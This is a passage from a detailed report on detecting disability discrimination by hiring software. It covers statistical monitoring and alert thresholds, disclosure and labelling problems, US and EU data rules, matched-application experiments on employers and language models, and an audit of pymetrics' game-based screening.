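| Wealth reaches 5 | At most 20% over the monitor's lifetime | Staff review each new rejection in the category and try the system with disabled users |
| Wealth reaches 20 in a separate bet that the gap exceeds 5 points | At most 5% over the monitor's lifetime | The service stops using the software's score for the category and reopens past rejections |

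The first level depends on the size of the gap alone, the second on the strength of the evidence that any gap exists, and the third on both. If the evidence is strong but the gap is only two points, the service can correct the software at its next update without suspending it.

If the true rates are 50% and 35% and the category has 20 candidates a month, wealth would reach 5 after roughly four months and the third level after about 15 months, even with well-chosen stakes. Human review therefore has to protect candidates for more than a year. In a category with two candidates a month, reaching the same levels would take ten times as long, and monitoring would in practice depend entirely on the caseworker reading files.

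Review can also fail, because a reviewer who reads one file at a time can nearly always find a plausible reason for a rejection, such as a gap in employment, and so explain away a pattern that is visible only across files. Reviewers should read the rejected files together, alongside some from successful candidates in the reference group, and look for a shared barrier such as a time limit or a distance filter. It would help if they had to record their decisions and reasons by a fixed date, and if they did not work for the team that bought the software.

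The service also needs a rule for when to restart the monitor. A software update is not a reason to restart, because the betting test remains valid when the software changes. A vendor might argue that each update makes the old evidence irrelevant, but if wealth went back to 1 with every monthly update, it would almost never reach the alert threshold of 20. Restarting makes sense after an alert and a repair, though each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

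## Surveys and records: who is counted as disabled

The tests and thresholds described so far require the monitor to know which candidates are disabled, but private employers usually know this about only a few applicants.

### How many applicants tell employers

Evenbreak's *Disabled people's views on barriers to work* (2023) reports a survey of over 3,000 disabled people by Evenbreak, a British social enterprise, and the pollster YouGov. In the survey, 23% said they would disclose their disability on the application, 12% at interview and 22% not at all. If people behave as they say, records at the first CV screen would identify fewer than a quarter of disabled applicants. Disability Rights UK's *Sharing Information on Disability* (2024) gives a much higher figure, 76%, but it covers people who had told an education or training provider as well as those who had told an employer. Telling a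 university to get a grant is a very different decision from telling an employer who has not yet read your CV.

Employers' own records show lower figures. US federal contractors used to have to give every applicant a form asking about disability. *The 2016 Survey Results on Disability Self-Identification Rates*, a small survey of contractors by DCI Consulting, found that an average of 63% of applicants returned the form, and that those who said they had a disability made up 2.5% of all applicants. Disability:IN (2025), a nonprofit that works with large companies, reported that the median share of new hires who identify as disabled rose from 2.15% in 2019 to 5.0% in 2024. The number of companies in its survey tripled over that period, so some of the rise may come from a different mix of companies.

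Between 10% and 16% of working-age Americans report a disability, according to *The Participation of People with Disabilities in the Workplace*, a research review. It argues that applicant pools probably include more disabled people than managers notice.

If 2.5% of applicants disclose a disability, an employer with 1,000 applicants would have about 25 people in the disability group. It would need nearly 8,000 applicants to reach the minimum of 195 people for detecting a gap between 50% and 40%.

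Public employment services also have gaps in their records. *Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined four federal job programmes. About 7% of participants reported a disability, and about 10% did not answer the question. Of those who reported a disability, 43% did not give its type, so a monitor comparing disability categories would have to leave these people out. The completeness of the data also varied widely by state, so an apparent regional gap might partly reflect how local staff fill in forms. GAO recommended that the Department of Labor do more to collect the missing types, but the department disagreed.

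### Why some people stay silent

Some people cannot hide a disability. A contributor to the Disability Rights UK guide, who can see only light and dark, writes that she has "never had a choice" about disclosing hers, because she needs accessible documents and someone to guide her into the interview room. Others may not disclose because they consider the matter private, do not need adjustments, are unsure of the law or fear prejudice. The most common reason for disclosing, given by 35% of respondents, was to get support or adjustments.

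Fear of prejudice is reasonable, especially for people with psychiatric disabilities. *Systematic review of beliefs, behaviours and influencing factors associated with disclosure* looked at ten papers on whether employers are less likely to hire applicants who disclose a mental health problem. In eight, such applicants were rated less employable than applicants with a physical disability or none. In one, applicants with depression were less likely to be appointed than applicants with a history of diabetes. *Factors Affecting Disability Disclosure in Employment Setting for Individuals with Intellectual Disability* reports that people with intellectual disabilities are also reluctant to disclose and expect discrimination. Employers' records therefore probably undercount psychiatric and intellectual disabilities more than visible physical ones.

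*Disclosing non-visible disabilities in educational workplaces* found that employees were more likely to disclose if they felt supported, respected and secure in their jobs, and that some told only a few trusted colleagues. Applicants do not have that security, and they are dealing with strangers. If a language model reads the whole application, they also cannot know how it will treat their answer about disability.

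### Forms, functional questions and certificates

Who is counted as disabled also depends on where the label comes from. The US contractors' form, OFCCP's *Voluntary Self-Identification of Disability* (2023), asked people whether they had a disability or had ever had one, and let them answer yes, no or "I do not want to answer". Contractors told DCI Consulting that some employees who may meet the legal definition do not consider themselves disabled, so a form like this misses them as well as people who are afraid to answer.

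Functional questions ask what a person has difficulty doing, without using the word "disability". The best-known set comes from the Washington Group, a United Nations body on disability statistics. Its short version asks about seeing, hearing, walking, remembering or concentrating, self-care and communicating. Analysts usually count people as disabled if they report "a lot of difficulty" with at least one of these, or cannot do it at all. This includes people who would not tick a disability box, but it leaves out many people with depression, anxiety, epilepsy or dyslexia, whose difficulties may not fit any of the six questions.

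The share of people counted as disabled depends heavily on the questions asked. *Disability, Job Satisfaction, and Workplace Accommodations* surveyed 993 employees of one US healthcare organisation. Based on broad questions about functional limitations and social interaction, 23.0% of them were disabled. Based on the six kinds of disability in US Census data, which resemble the Washington Group's, 18.4% were, a fifth fewer. Both figures are far above the 9.4% in Census data for healthcare workers in the same state, possibly because disabled employees were more likely to take part in the survey.

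A placement service that relies on official certification knows the disability status of all its candidates, but many disabled people are not on its register. Italian law, for example, generally requires a certified loss of working capacity above 45% to register. This excludes people below that level, people still waiting for an assessment, and people who never applied because they feared stigma. A monitor can check whether the service treats its registered candidates alike, but the result does not apply to people who are not registered.

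| Source of label | Whom it misses | Main use in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary form | People who fear disclosure or do not see themselves as disabled | Comparing disabled applicants with others |
| Functional questions | Many people with psychiatric, episodic or learning conditions | Estimating how many applicants are disabled |
| Official certificate | People who are below the threshold, undiagnosed or not registered | Comparing disability categories within a placement service |

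### How non-disclosure distorts the impact ratio

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for jobs through the same software. Of these, 150 are disabled, but only 50 of the 150 disclose their disability. The number selected is an average, so it is not a whole number.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 850 | 425 | 50% |
| Disabled, disclosed | 50 | 22.5 | 45% |
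| Disabled, not disclosed | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The true selection rate for disabled applicants is 52.5 / 150, or 35%, so the true impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. The monitor counts only the 50 who disclosed as disabled and compares them with the other 950, of whom the software selected 455, or 47.9%. It calculates an impact ratio of 0.45 / 0.479, or about 0.94, and raises no alert.

Including disabled applicants who did not disclose in the comparison group causes only a small part of this error. If disabled applicants had been selected at 35% whether or not they disclosed, the monitor would have reported 0.72. Most of the error arises because those who disclosed were selected much more often than those who did not, perhaps because they asked for and received adjustments.

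The monitor can also overstate the disparity. If the applicants who disclose a disability are mainly people with severe impairments that they cannot avoid disclosing, the software might select 25% of them and 40% of the disabled applicants who do not disclose. The true ratio would still be 0.70, but the monitor would show 0.51.

Collecting more data doesn't correct for wrong labels. With 100 times as many applicants, the monitor in the first case would estimate a gap of about 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.3), although the true gap is 15 points. A sequential test has the same weakness, because its guarantee covers only errors due to chance, not those due to wrong labels.

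Changes in disclosure can trigger an alert when the software has not changed. Suppose the employer runs a campaign to reassure applicants, and 50 of the 100 silent applicants now disclose. If the software still selects 30% of them, the reported ratio falls from 0.94 to 0.77. The new ratio is closer to the truth, but it looks as if the employer has started to discriminate. A monitor should track the disclosure rate alongside the impact ratio, and staff should check whether the disclosure rate has changed before they interpret an alert.

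### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An employer can calculate how much disabled applicants who have not disclosed could change the impact ratio. Suppose a reliable survey suggests that 15% of applicants are disabled, so about 100 have not disclosed. The employer does not know how many of them the software selected, but the impact ratio would be 0.28 if it selected none and 1.96 if it selected all. These bounds require no assumption about how the software treats these applicants, but they are too wide to be of much use.

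A sensitivity analysis replaces the extremes with a range of plausible assumptions. If H is the number of hidden disabled applicants and h is their selection rate, then in this example:

impact ratio = [(22.5 + Hh) / (50 + H)] / [(455 − Hh) / (950 − H)]

The next table shows the result for different assumptions. The reported ratio is 0.94 in every case.

| Disabled applicants in total | h = 20% | h = 30% | h = 40% | h = 50% |
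|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 1.03 |

The selection rate (h) of disabled applicants who did not disclose matters more than their number. With 150 disabled applicants, the ratio falls below 0.8 if h is under about 37%, which is 8 points below the rate for those who disclosed. A gap of that size is quite plausible, so an employer should not treat the 0.94 ratio as reassuring.

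People who disclose later, for instance after they are hired, cannot be used to estimate h. The software selected all of them, so they include none of the hidden applicants it rejected.

Two anonymous surveys, one of all applicants and one of those selected, would work better in principle. Nobody has to attach a disability label to a named application. In the example, 15% of applicants are disabled but only 11% of those selected are, so the impact ratio is (0.11 / 0.15) / (0.89 / 0.85), or 0.70. The method fails if disabled people are more willing to answer in one survey than in the other. Also, when few people are selected, chance can easily produce a four-percentage-point difference.

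### Guessing disability from other data

A monitor could try to infer disability from proxies such as gaps in employment, slow test times or the use of a screen reader. Suppose 150 of 1,000 applicants are disabled, and a model flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 120 disabled people and 85 non-disabled people, so about 41% of the flags are wrong. Even if these errors are unrelated to selection, mixing the groups raises the ratio of selection rates from 0.70 to 0.83, just above the four-fifths threshold.

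In practice, a proxy's errors would often be related to selection. In the Disability Rights UK survey, 7% of respondents gave explaining gaps in an application or CV as a reason for sharing information about their disability, so gaps carry some information about disability. But many people have gaps because they raised children or lost a job. If the software marks down everyone with a gap, a monitor that uses gaps as a proxy for disability will mostly measure how the software treats gaps. Screen reader use is a more accurate sign, but it mainly identifies blind applicants and misses people with depression.

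Inferring disability from proxies also overrides a person's decision not to disclose it. An employer that stores a guess about someone's mental health creates a sensitive record that may be wrong and that a recruiter could misuse. Grouping applicants by the barrier they face avoids this, for example by comparing completion rates for keyboard and mouse users.

### US rules: the end of the form and the 7% goal

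Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal contractors to take active steps to employ disabled people. Under a 2013 rule, contractors had to ask applicants about disability before making an offer, ask employees again at least every five years, and keep figures on disabled applicants and hires. Larger contractors also had to compare the share of disabled workers in each job group with a 7% goal. They could miss the goal without violating the rule, as long as they made the comparison.

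The Department of Labor proposed ending these requirements in July 2025. An overwhelming majority of public commenters objected, according to DCI Consulting's *Public Comments Oppose OFCCP’s Proposed Changes to Disability Regs*. The department's final rule, *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (OFCCP, 2026), still removed the question, the form, the record-keeping on applicants and the 7% goal. The changes took effect on 21 September 2026, according to National Organization on Disability's *What Employers Need to Know* (2026). Some recent advice is therefore out of date, including Goldstein's *Disability Self-Identification Form Approved for Use by Federal Contractors Through July 2029*.

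OFCCP, the office that oversees federal contractors, based the change mainly on the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which bars employers from asking applicants whether they are disabled before making a job offer. In its view, an invitation to disclose is still a question, even if answering is voluntary. EEOC guidance had allowed such invitations for affirmative action, and a federal appeals court upheld the 2013 rule in 2014. OFCCP rejects the guidance as contrary to the ADA and says the court relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since overruled.

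The new rule does not forbid contractors to ask about disability. A contractor that believes it has a lawful basis may continue, but it can no longer argue that a federal regulation required the question. Many will probably stop asking. OFCCP also rejected a proposal to collect the information anonymously after a job offer, saying that the ADA has no exception for anonymous questions and that anonymity is hard to ensure in small applicant pools.

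Before the rule became final, Disability:IN argued that companies would find it much harder to measure their recruitment efforts without the form, and that the form's list of conditions helped people learn that the law protects them. OFCCP replied that contractors can review job requirements and make application systems accessible without knowing who is disabled. Such checks can find a test that does not work with a screen reader, but they are much less likely to reveal that a scoring model ranks disabled applicants lower for reasons nobody anticipated.

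One disabled commenter supported the change because people with non-obvious disabilities, including himself, often did not disclose them, which made the data unreliable. The example above supports his point. The form was a poor basis for detecting discrimination at a single employer with 25 disclosed applicants, so that employer loses little statistical information without it. Vendors and researchers lose more because they could have pooled answers from hundreds of contractors.

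### EU rules: permission with conditions

European data protection law generally forbids using health data, which includes most disability records, without a specific legal ground. The EU's AI Act originally gave providers of high-risk AI systems, which include hiring software, such a ground so that they could detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, such as employers and employment services. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

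The new Article 4a allows this use only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The organisation must replace names with codes or take similar precautions, restrict access, and record why it needed the data. It must not let other parties access the data and must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep the "strictly necessary" standard, the National Law Review reported in January.

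Under these conditions, a service would have to explain why tests with invented applicants are not enough, for instance because they cannot show how many real applicants abandon an inaccessible form. Deleting individual records is easier to reconcile with a betting test than with most other methods, since the test can continue with only the current wealth and any unpaired cases. But after deleting the records, the service can no longer check whether a gap was confined to one region or education level.

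The article permits deployers to use health data but does not require them to look for bias, so an employer that would rather not know about a disability gap can decline to collect the data.

### Keeping the data safe

Applicants who disclose a disability take a personal risk, but any benefit from monitoring is shared by everyone in the group. In the example, 50 people took that risk and the monitoring result was still 0.94. Employers should not ask for disability data unless they have a realistic plan to reach a useful sample and have committed to act on the results.

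One safeguard is to keep the answers away from recruiters. In Britain, employers usually collect them on a separate equal-opportunities form. Liverpool John Moores University's *Your rights* warns that filling in this form does not count as telling the employer about a disability. An applicant who ticks the box expecting extra time on a test may therefore not get it, so employers should explain on the form how to request adjustments.

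An independent third party can provide stronger separation, as in the monitor that He and colleagues designed with InfoJobs. The employer gives each applicant a random code, which the applicant uses to answer the third party's questions directly. The employer then sends the third party a list of codes and decisions and gets back only group totals, so recruiters never see an individual answer.

It is unclear whether this arrangement complies with the EU's ban on access by other parties. A contractor that processes data only on the employer's instructions may not count as another party. An independent body that serves many employers might, and it would then need a different legal ground, such as the applicants' consent. In the US, a question that a third party asks on an employer's behalf may still count as the employer's.

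Group totals can also expose individuals. Suppose a regional office reports 40 candidates, 25 with physical disabilities and 12 with psychiatric disabilities, and leaves the sensory category blank because it is small. Subtraction shows that the blank category has three members. If the report also shows that the software recommended 20 people, 14 from the physical category and six from the psychiatric one, then it recommended none of the three. Anyone who knows that one of the candidates is deaf can then work out that the software did not recommend her.

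Hiding small numbers in this way is called small-cell suppression, and it works only if readers cannot work out the missing figure from the others. To prevent that, the office could leave out a second category or merge regions before publishing. Frequent updates can also expose individual results. If a running total rises from 11 to 12 candidates in a week, the change in recommendations reveals the newest candidate's result, so quarterly figures are safer than weekly ones.

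A service should suppress cells only in what it publishes, not in the data the monitor analyses. Here the blank cell hides the worst result in the region. Those who hold the data can still combine such cells across regions in a Mantel-Haenszel test and ask a caseworker to read the three files.

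## Experiments with matched applications

An employer that knows the disability status of only a few applicants can still test how its software responds to disability by writing the applications itself. It makes a copy of an application that differs only in a disability signal, such as a sentence in the cover letter, and submits both. Economists have long sent matched applications like these to employers. More recently, researchers have given them to language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and which employers now also use to screen résumés.

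### Comparing the two versions

Suppose a vendor runs 600 pairs through its screening software and gets these invented results:

| | Disabled version advanced | Disabled version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original advanced | 270 | 30 |
| Original rejected | 12 | 288 |

The software advanced 300 of the originals (50%) and 282 of the disabled versions (47%), so the impact ratio is 0.94. A z-test that treats the versions as two unrelated groups gives a p-value of about 0.30. McNemar's test looks only at the 42 pairs in which the two versions got different decisions. If the signal had no effect, about half of those pairs should favour the original. Here 30 do and 12 do not:

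χ² = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.7

The p-value is about 0.005. Matching removes differences in applicants' skills and experience, which cause most of the chance variation in an ordinary comparison. An exact version of the test is safer when fewer than about 25 pairs differ.

If the software gives scores, the analyst subtracts one version's score from the other's and tests whether the differences centre on zero. If the paired applications also differ in other ways, such as education, paired regression estimates the effect of each difference separately.

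Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so some matched applications will get different results by chance. A vendor can measure how often this happens by also submitting pairs of identical applications. Matching helps less as this random variation increases. If every decision were independent of the others, 600 matched pairs would be no more informative than two unmatched groups of 600 applications each.

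Real employers may become suspicious if they receive two nearly identical applications, so some researchers send each employer one randomly chosen version and compare responses across employers. This requires a larger sample.

### How human employers respond

In the summer of 2013, Ameri, Schur and colleagues sent one application to each of 6,016 US employers advertising accounting jobs (*The Disability Employment Puzzle*, 2015). A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome, and a third disclosed no disability. Every letter mentioned volunteering for a disability organisation, so that volunteering could not explain a gap between the groups. The researchers chose these two conditions because neither should make an accountant less productive.

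Employers showed interest in 6.58% of the applicants without a disability and 4.87% of those with one, a ratio of 0.74. The gap was wider for certified accountants with six years' experience (2.57 percentage points) than for new graduates (0.86 points). Applicants with a disability were invited to interview 11% less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ameri and colleagues think they probably underestimated the gaps, because some employers or their software may never have read the cover letter, which disclosed the disability.

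*Disability discrimination in hiring* (Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe, 2025) reviews 69 experimental studies published since 1972. The next table combines results from the review with those of Ameri and colleagues.

| Disability | Setting | Response rate, not disabled | Response rate, disabled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord injury | US, accounting | 6.6% | 4.8% | 0.73 |
| Asperger's syndrome | US, accounting | 6.6% | 4.9% | 0.75 |
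| Cerebral palsy, wheelchair user | UK, secretarial work | 45% | 29% | 0.64 |
| Past depression | Hong Kong | 36% | 13% | 0.36 |

The table cannot be used to rank disabilities, because the experiments took place in different countries, occupations and decades. Studies in which the same evaluators judged people with different conditions allow better comparisons. Most of those that compared psychiatric with physical disabilities found that people with psychiatric disabilities fared worse, and four found a particularly strong stigma against blindness. Schwitter and colleagues found no experiments with real vacancies on intellectual disability or epilepsy, so there is no benchmark of this kind for how human employers treat applicants with either condition.

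Research has found that people behave differently when they know they are being studied. All 14 experiments that tested actual screening decisions about wheelchair users, including one that used a language model, found a significant penalty. Most studies that asked participants to rate hypothetical candidates with visible disabilities found no significant difference. An employer therefore cannot rely on what its recruiters say about their own attitudes.

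*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) is the broadest summary, pooling 306 experiments on ten grounds of discrimination, with over 900,000 applications. Its "discrimination ratio" is calculated in the same way as an impact ratio, by dividing one group's rate of positive responses by the other's. For disability the ratio is 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.66), meaning that disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses. The pooled reductions are around 40% for both physical and mental disabilities, but results vary widely between studies.

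### Early tests of language models

In 2024, Glazko and colleagues tested a GPT-based résumé screener by adding disability-related items, such as awards, to a résumé. The experiment covered depression, blindness, autism and wheelchair use. An award would normally help a candidate, but according to Schwitter and colleagues' review, in 90% of cases the screener ranked the résumé with no mention of depression above the one that mentioned it.

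Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias in LLM-Driven Candidate Selection*, tested how applicants' answers on a disability disclosure form affect which candidate a model picks. They gave five small or older models a choice of three candidates with the same name, sex and race, and told the models that all three had similar qualifications. One candidate reported a current or past disability, one reported never having had a disability, and one answered "I do not want to answer". Each model had to pick one candidate for each of 16 occupations, including cashier and software developer.

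All five models picked the candidate without a disability most often in every occupation, so declining to answer did not protect candidates. Llama 3.2 and Mistral picked the candidate who declined to answer more often than the disabled one, while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. When asked to explain one of its choices, Mistral wrote that the candidate's answer suggested he had built a career "without needing accommodations" and might be more confident.

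These results show the direction of the models' bias but probably exaggerate how much a disability would matter in practice. The candidates differed only in their disclosure answers and their position in the list, which the researchers randomised, so a model had no other basis for choosing between them. Candidates on a real shortlist differ in many other ways. Employers can avoid this particular risk by keeping disclosure answers out of anything the model reads.

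### Twenty-nine models and 177 occupations

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. For each of 177 US occupations, the researchers generated 100 candidates from public labour statistics and turned each one into a résumé. They made eight versions of each résumé, covering every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not disabled. A short block near the top stated all three attributes but gave no type of disability, so the experiment cannot compare disability categories.

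Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times. The two always came from different profiles, so they differed in qualifications as well, and the researchers used paired regression to separate the effects:

log odds of choosing candidate A over candidate B = sum of (weight × difference between A and B)

Differences between the candidates include education, work experience, grades, skills, sex, race and disability. Across the 20 models with post-training (further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant), the weight on disability was −0.066, which multiplies a candidate's odds of being chosen by 0.94. Between two otherwise identical candidates, the disabled one would be chosen about 48.3% of the time. Having half a year less education carries about the same penalty.

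The same models selected women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. A vendor that tested for bias against women and Black candidates and assumed the results also held for disability would have expected the models to favor disabled candidates, when they disfavored them.

The 6% penalty is also an average across models, and some of them favoured disabled candidates. An employer therefore cannot assume that its own model has a 6% penalty, or any penalty. The experiment included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may behave differently.

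### Where the penalty comes from

Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with the same models before post-training. Disabled candidates' odds of selection were about 3% lower before post-training and 8% lower after. Measured by the regression weight, the penalty grew by 152%. Because the comparison holds each model's basic design fixed, it is good evidence that post-training enlarges the penalty.

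The evidence on why post-training helped the other two groups but not disabled candidates is weaker. The developers of Olmo 3 have published its training data, so the researchers could examine the safety-related part. Disability came up in 4.6% of those conversations, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider for text advocating a group's equality, where disability appeared 40% less often than race and 34% less often than gender. This sparse coverage could explain the difference. Researchers could test this directly by adding text that advocates equality for disabled people, retraining the model and checking whether the penalty shrinks.

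The penalty averaged 6%, but when a résumé had no work experience, disabled candidates' odds were about 11% lower than those of otherwise identical candidates. In post-trained models, the penalty also rose with the share of disabled workers in an occupation, from roughly 4% where that share was smallest to 9% where it was largest.

### Are models fairer than employers?

Wang and colleagues compare their 6% with the 41% from human experiments and conclude that language models greatly reduce the disability penalty. This is plausible, but the two figures measure different things. Employers in the human experiments were filling real vacancies and could ignore every applicant, whereas the models had to choose one of two candidates. Each résumé given to the models also listed sex, race and disability in a standard block. Models may discriminate less when protected characteristics are so prominent,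 just as people are more careful when they know they are in a study.

The 41% figure also combines many countries and occupations. Ameri and colleagues' 26% is a closer match for the United States, though it covers only accounting. The models' average penalty is much smaller than even that 26%.

Wang and colleagues also worry about scale, because many firms may use the same model. Discrimination by human employers is concentrated in a minority of firms, so an applicant rejected by one can try another. This argument is weaker for disability than for race and sex, because the models were not all biased in the same direction on disability. But if most employers in an industry bought the same biased product, a disabled applicant would face the same penalty at each of them.

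### What models write about disabled candidates

Selection rates do not show how a model describes a candidate to the recruiter who makes the final decision. For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked six models to write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a schoolteacher or software developer. One of the 47 candidate profiles stated no identity. The others described a candidate who was blind, was autistic or had cerebral palsy, and many also gave a gender, a nationality (American or Indian) or an Indian caste. Each model wrote five conversations for every combination of profile and job, for a total of 2,820 across the six models.

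The researchers defined eight kinds of harmful language with help from disabled experts. They used another language model to label the conversations, after checking its labels against 165 conversations they had labelled by hand. At least one kind of harmful language appeared in 99.7% of conversations about disabled candidates and 43.3% of those about the candidate with no stated identity.

The models' language differed by disability. They tended to present blind candidates' competence as dependent on assistive technology. They were more likely to credit autistic candidates with exceptional abilities, and Gemini suggested that one might write "bug-free code". Models treated candidates as tokens of diversity, inspirations or people with special powers 10% to 51% more often when the profile added a marginalised gender or caste, but only 6% more often when it added a dominant one. Four widely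 used tools for detecting toxic text flagged none of the conversations.

The 99.7% figure needs caution because the definitions are broad enough to count the remark that "with the right tools", disabled people can be as productive as anyone else. A recruiter planning an accommodation might say something similar. The prompts also emphasize the candidate's identity. The differences between disabilities are more useful than the overall figure because they suggest what a reviewer should look for in a model's written assessments.

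An impact ratio would not reflect any of this language. A model could recommend blind and sighted candidates at the same rate and still give the recruiter a paragraph of doubts about every blind candidate.

### A penalty too small for an alert

A ratio of 0.94 in choices between two candidates does not directly give the selection rates in a large pool. For illustration, if a service selected 50% of its non-disabled candidates and 0.94 times that share, or 47%, of its disabled candidates, it would select 30 fewer of every thousand disabled candidates than it would at equal rates.

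With large groups, a four-fifths alert will almost never go off. In a category with 20 candidates a month, it will go off in about 20% of months, compared with 13% if the software were fair, so an alert is weak evidence of discrimination. If candidates faced the same penalty at three successive stages, the combined ratio would be 0.83, still above the 0.8 threshold.

A significance test would need roughly 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A service that handles 100 candidates with psychiatric disabilities each quarter would take 11 years to reach that number. The betting test would need about 3,300 pairs, which would take the same service just over eight years.

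Vendors can detect the same gap before release by testing with matched applications. If the system favours the original in 5% of pairs and the disabled version in 2%, as in the example at the start of this section, about 610 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A vendor that tests five disability categories and applies a Bonferroni correction needs about 900 pairs per category. Writing and checking 4,500 pairs takes substantial work, but it is much faster than waiting for real applicants, and no one loses a job during the test.

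A small matched test provides little evidence. With 50 pairs, the same software would reach different decisions on the two applications in only three or four pairs. Even if all four went against the application that indicated a disability, the exact p-value would be 0.125. Buyers should therefore ask a vendor how many pairs it tested and how large a penalty for disability the results can rule out.

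### Matched tests of ranking software

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents a worked example of testing ranking software, not an audit of a system in use. The researchers, mostly employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to write 100 base résumés for each of five jobs, plus nine variants of each base résumé. A matching model then scored every résumé against the job description.

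All nine variants passed the tests based on shortlisting. The largest average change in score was 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1, in favour of the variant that described the candidate as an older disabled woman. Disability always appeared with another characteristic. Even in the variant closest to the original, the candidate was disabled and also spoke English, so the effect of the language could hide the effect of disability.

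A bigger problem is that each résumé competed only against others with the same variant, so disabled versions never competed against non-disabled ones. If the software deducted the same number of points from every disabled candidate, their order and the shortlists would not change, and the penalty would show only in the average score.

For the same reason, McNemar's test could not detect a gap in this experiment. The test compares how many candidates dropped out of the top ten with how many moved in, and these numbers were always equal because both lists had exactly ten places. A vendor should instead replace one application at a time in the original pool with its disabled version, and check whether that version still makes the top ten against the same 99 competitors.

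Other parts of the method are worth copying. Yashwant and colleagues include résumés that do not fit the job, because software that raised the score of everyone with a certain label could pass a test that used only qualified candidates. They also set the pass marks before seeing the results, and they recommend measuring whether rewriting the résumés has accidentally changed the candidates' stated qualifications.

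### What a stated label leaves out

A matched test measures the effect of stating a disability, but in Evenbreak's survey only 23% of disabled people said they would disclose theirs on an application. For the others, the software may respond to consequences of disability, such as a gap in employment or a short work history. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, having no work experience lowered a candidate's odds far more than the disability label did. Matching holds work history constant, so the test does not measure this disadvantage, and hiding the disability label from the software does not remove it.

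A vendor can test some of these traces directly, for instance by submitting the same résumé with and without a two-year gap. This would show how much the gap hurts a candidate's chances, but, as with diplomas, someone would still have to judge whether the job justifies that penalty.

Schwitter and colleagues suggest that applicants could also signal less visible conditions by requesting an adjustment, such as receiving interview questions in advance. Matched pairs in which only one applicant makes such a request would show whether the request lowers the score, but not whether the applicant gets the adjustment or whether it works.

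Experiments with invented applicants also cannot reveal an inaccessible test or form, because no applicant has to use the application system. Language-model experiments usually end with the software's choice, before a recruiter reads its recommendation or meets the candidate. To find barriers at these points, an employer needs to have disabled people try the whole process and to examine records of what happened to real applicants at each stage.

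## Audits of hiring software in use

Vendors and employers rarely let outsiders see how their software treats real applicants. The largest exception is pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. Bommasani, Bana, Creel and colleagues obtained its records for December 2018 to December 2022 and analysed them in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information before publication but could not veto the findings.

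The study is about race and, more briefly, sex. Its published table of applicants' characteristics lists gender, race and country, but not disability.

### From games to recommendations

Pymetrics has applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each position, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then scores applicants on how they played, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation.

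On average, the models recommend 58% of a position's applicants. The researchers treat the other 42% as rejected, because the average position attracts about 2,400 applications and recruiters cannot read them all.

Pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model. In an earlier study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained the models to avoid adverse impact.

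### Pooled figures pass, single positions fail

The researchers compared each group with the group that had the highest selection rate, and flagged a position if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for their main results.

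| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions analysed | Flagged | Flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Every pooled ratio is well above the four-fifths threshold, yet about one position in ten still shows adverse impact on Black applicants after correction. Pooling hid these gaps, as in the invented two-region example, and grouping positions by occupation hid most of them too. In computing jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 15 of the 48 positions failed the test before correction and eight failed after it.

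About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives 26%, but in the paper that is the share of applications. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320.

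The software showed much less adverse impact by sex than by race. After correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact on women and one on men. An audit for sex bias alone would have given little reason to suspect the racial gaps.

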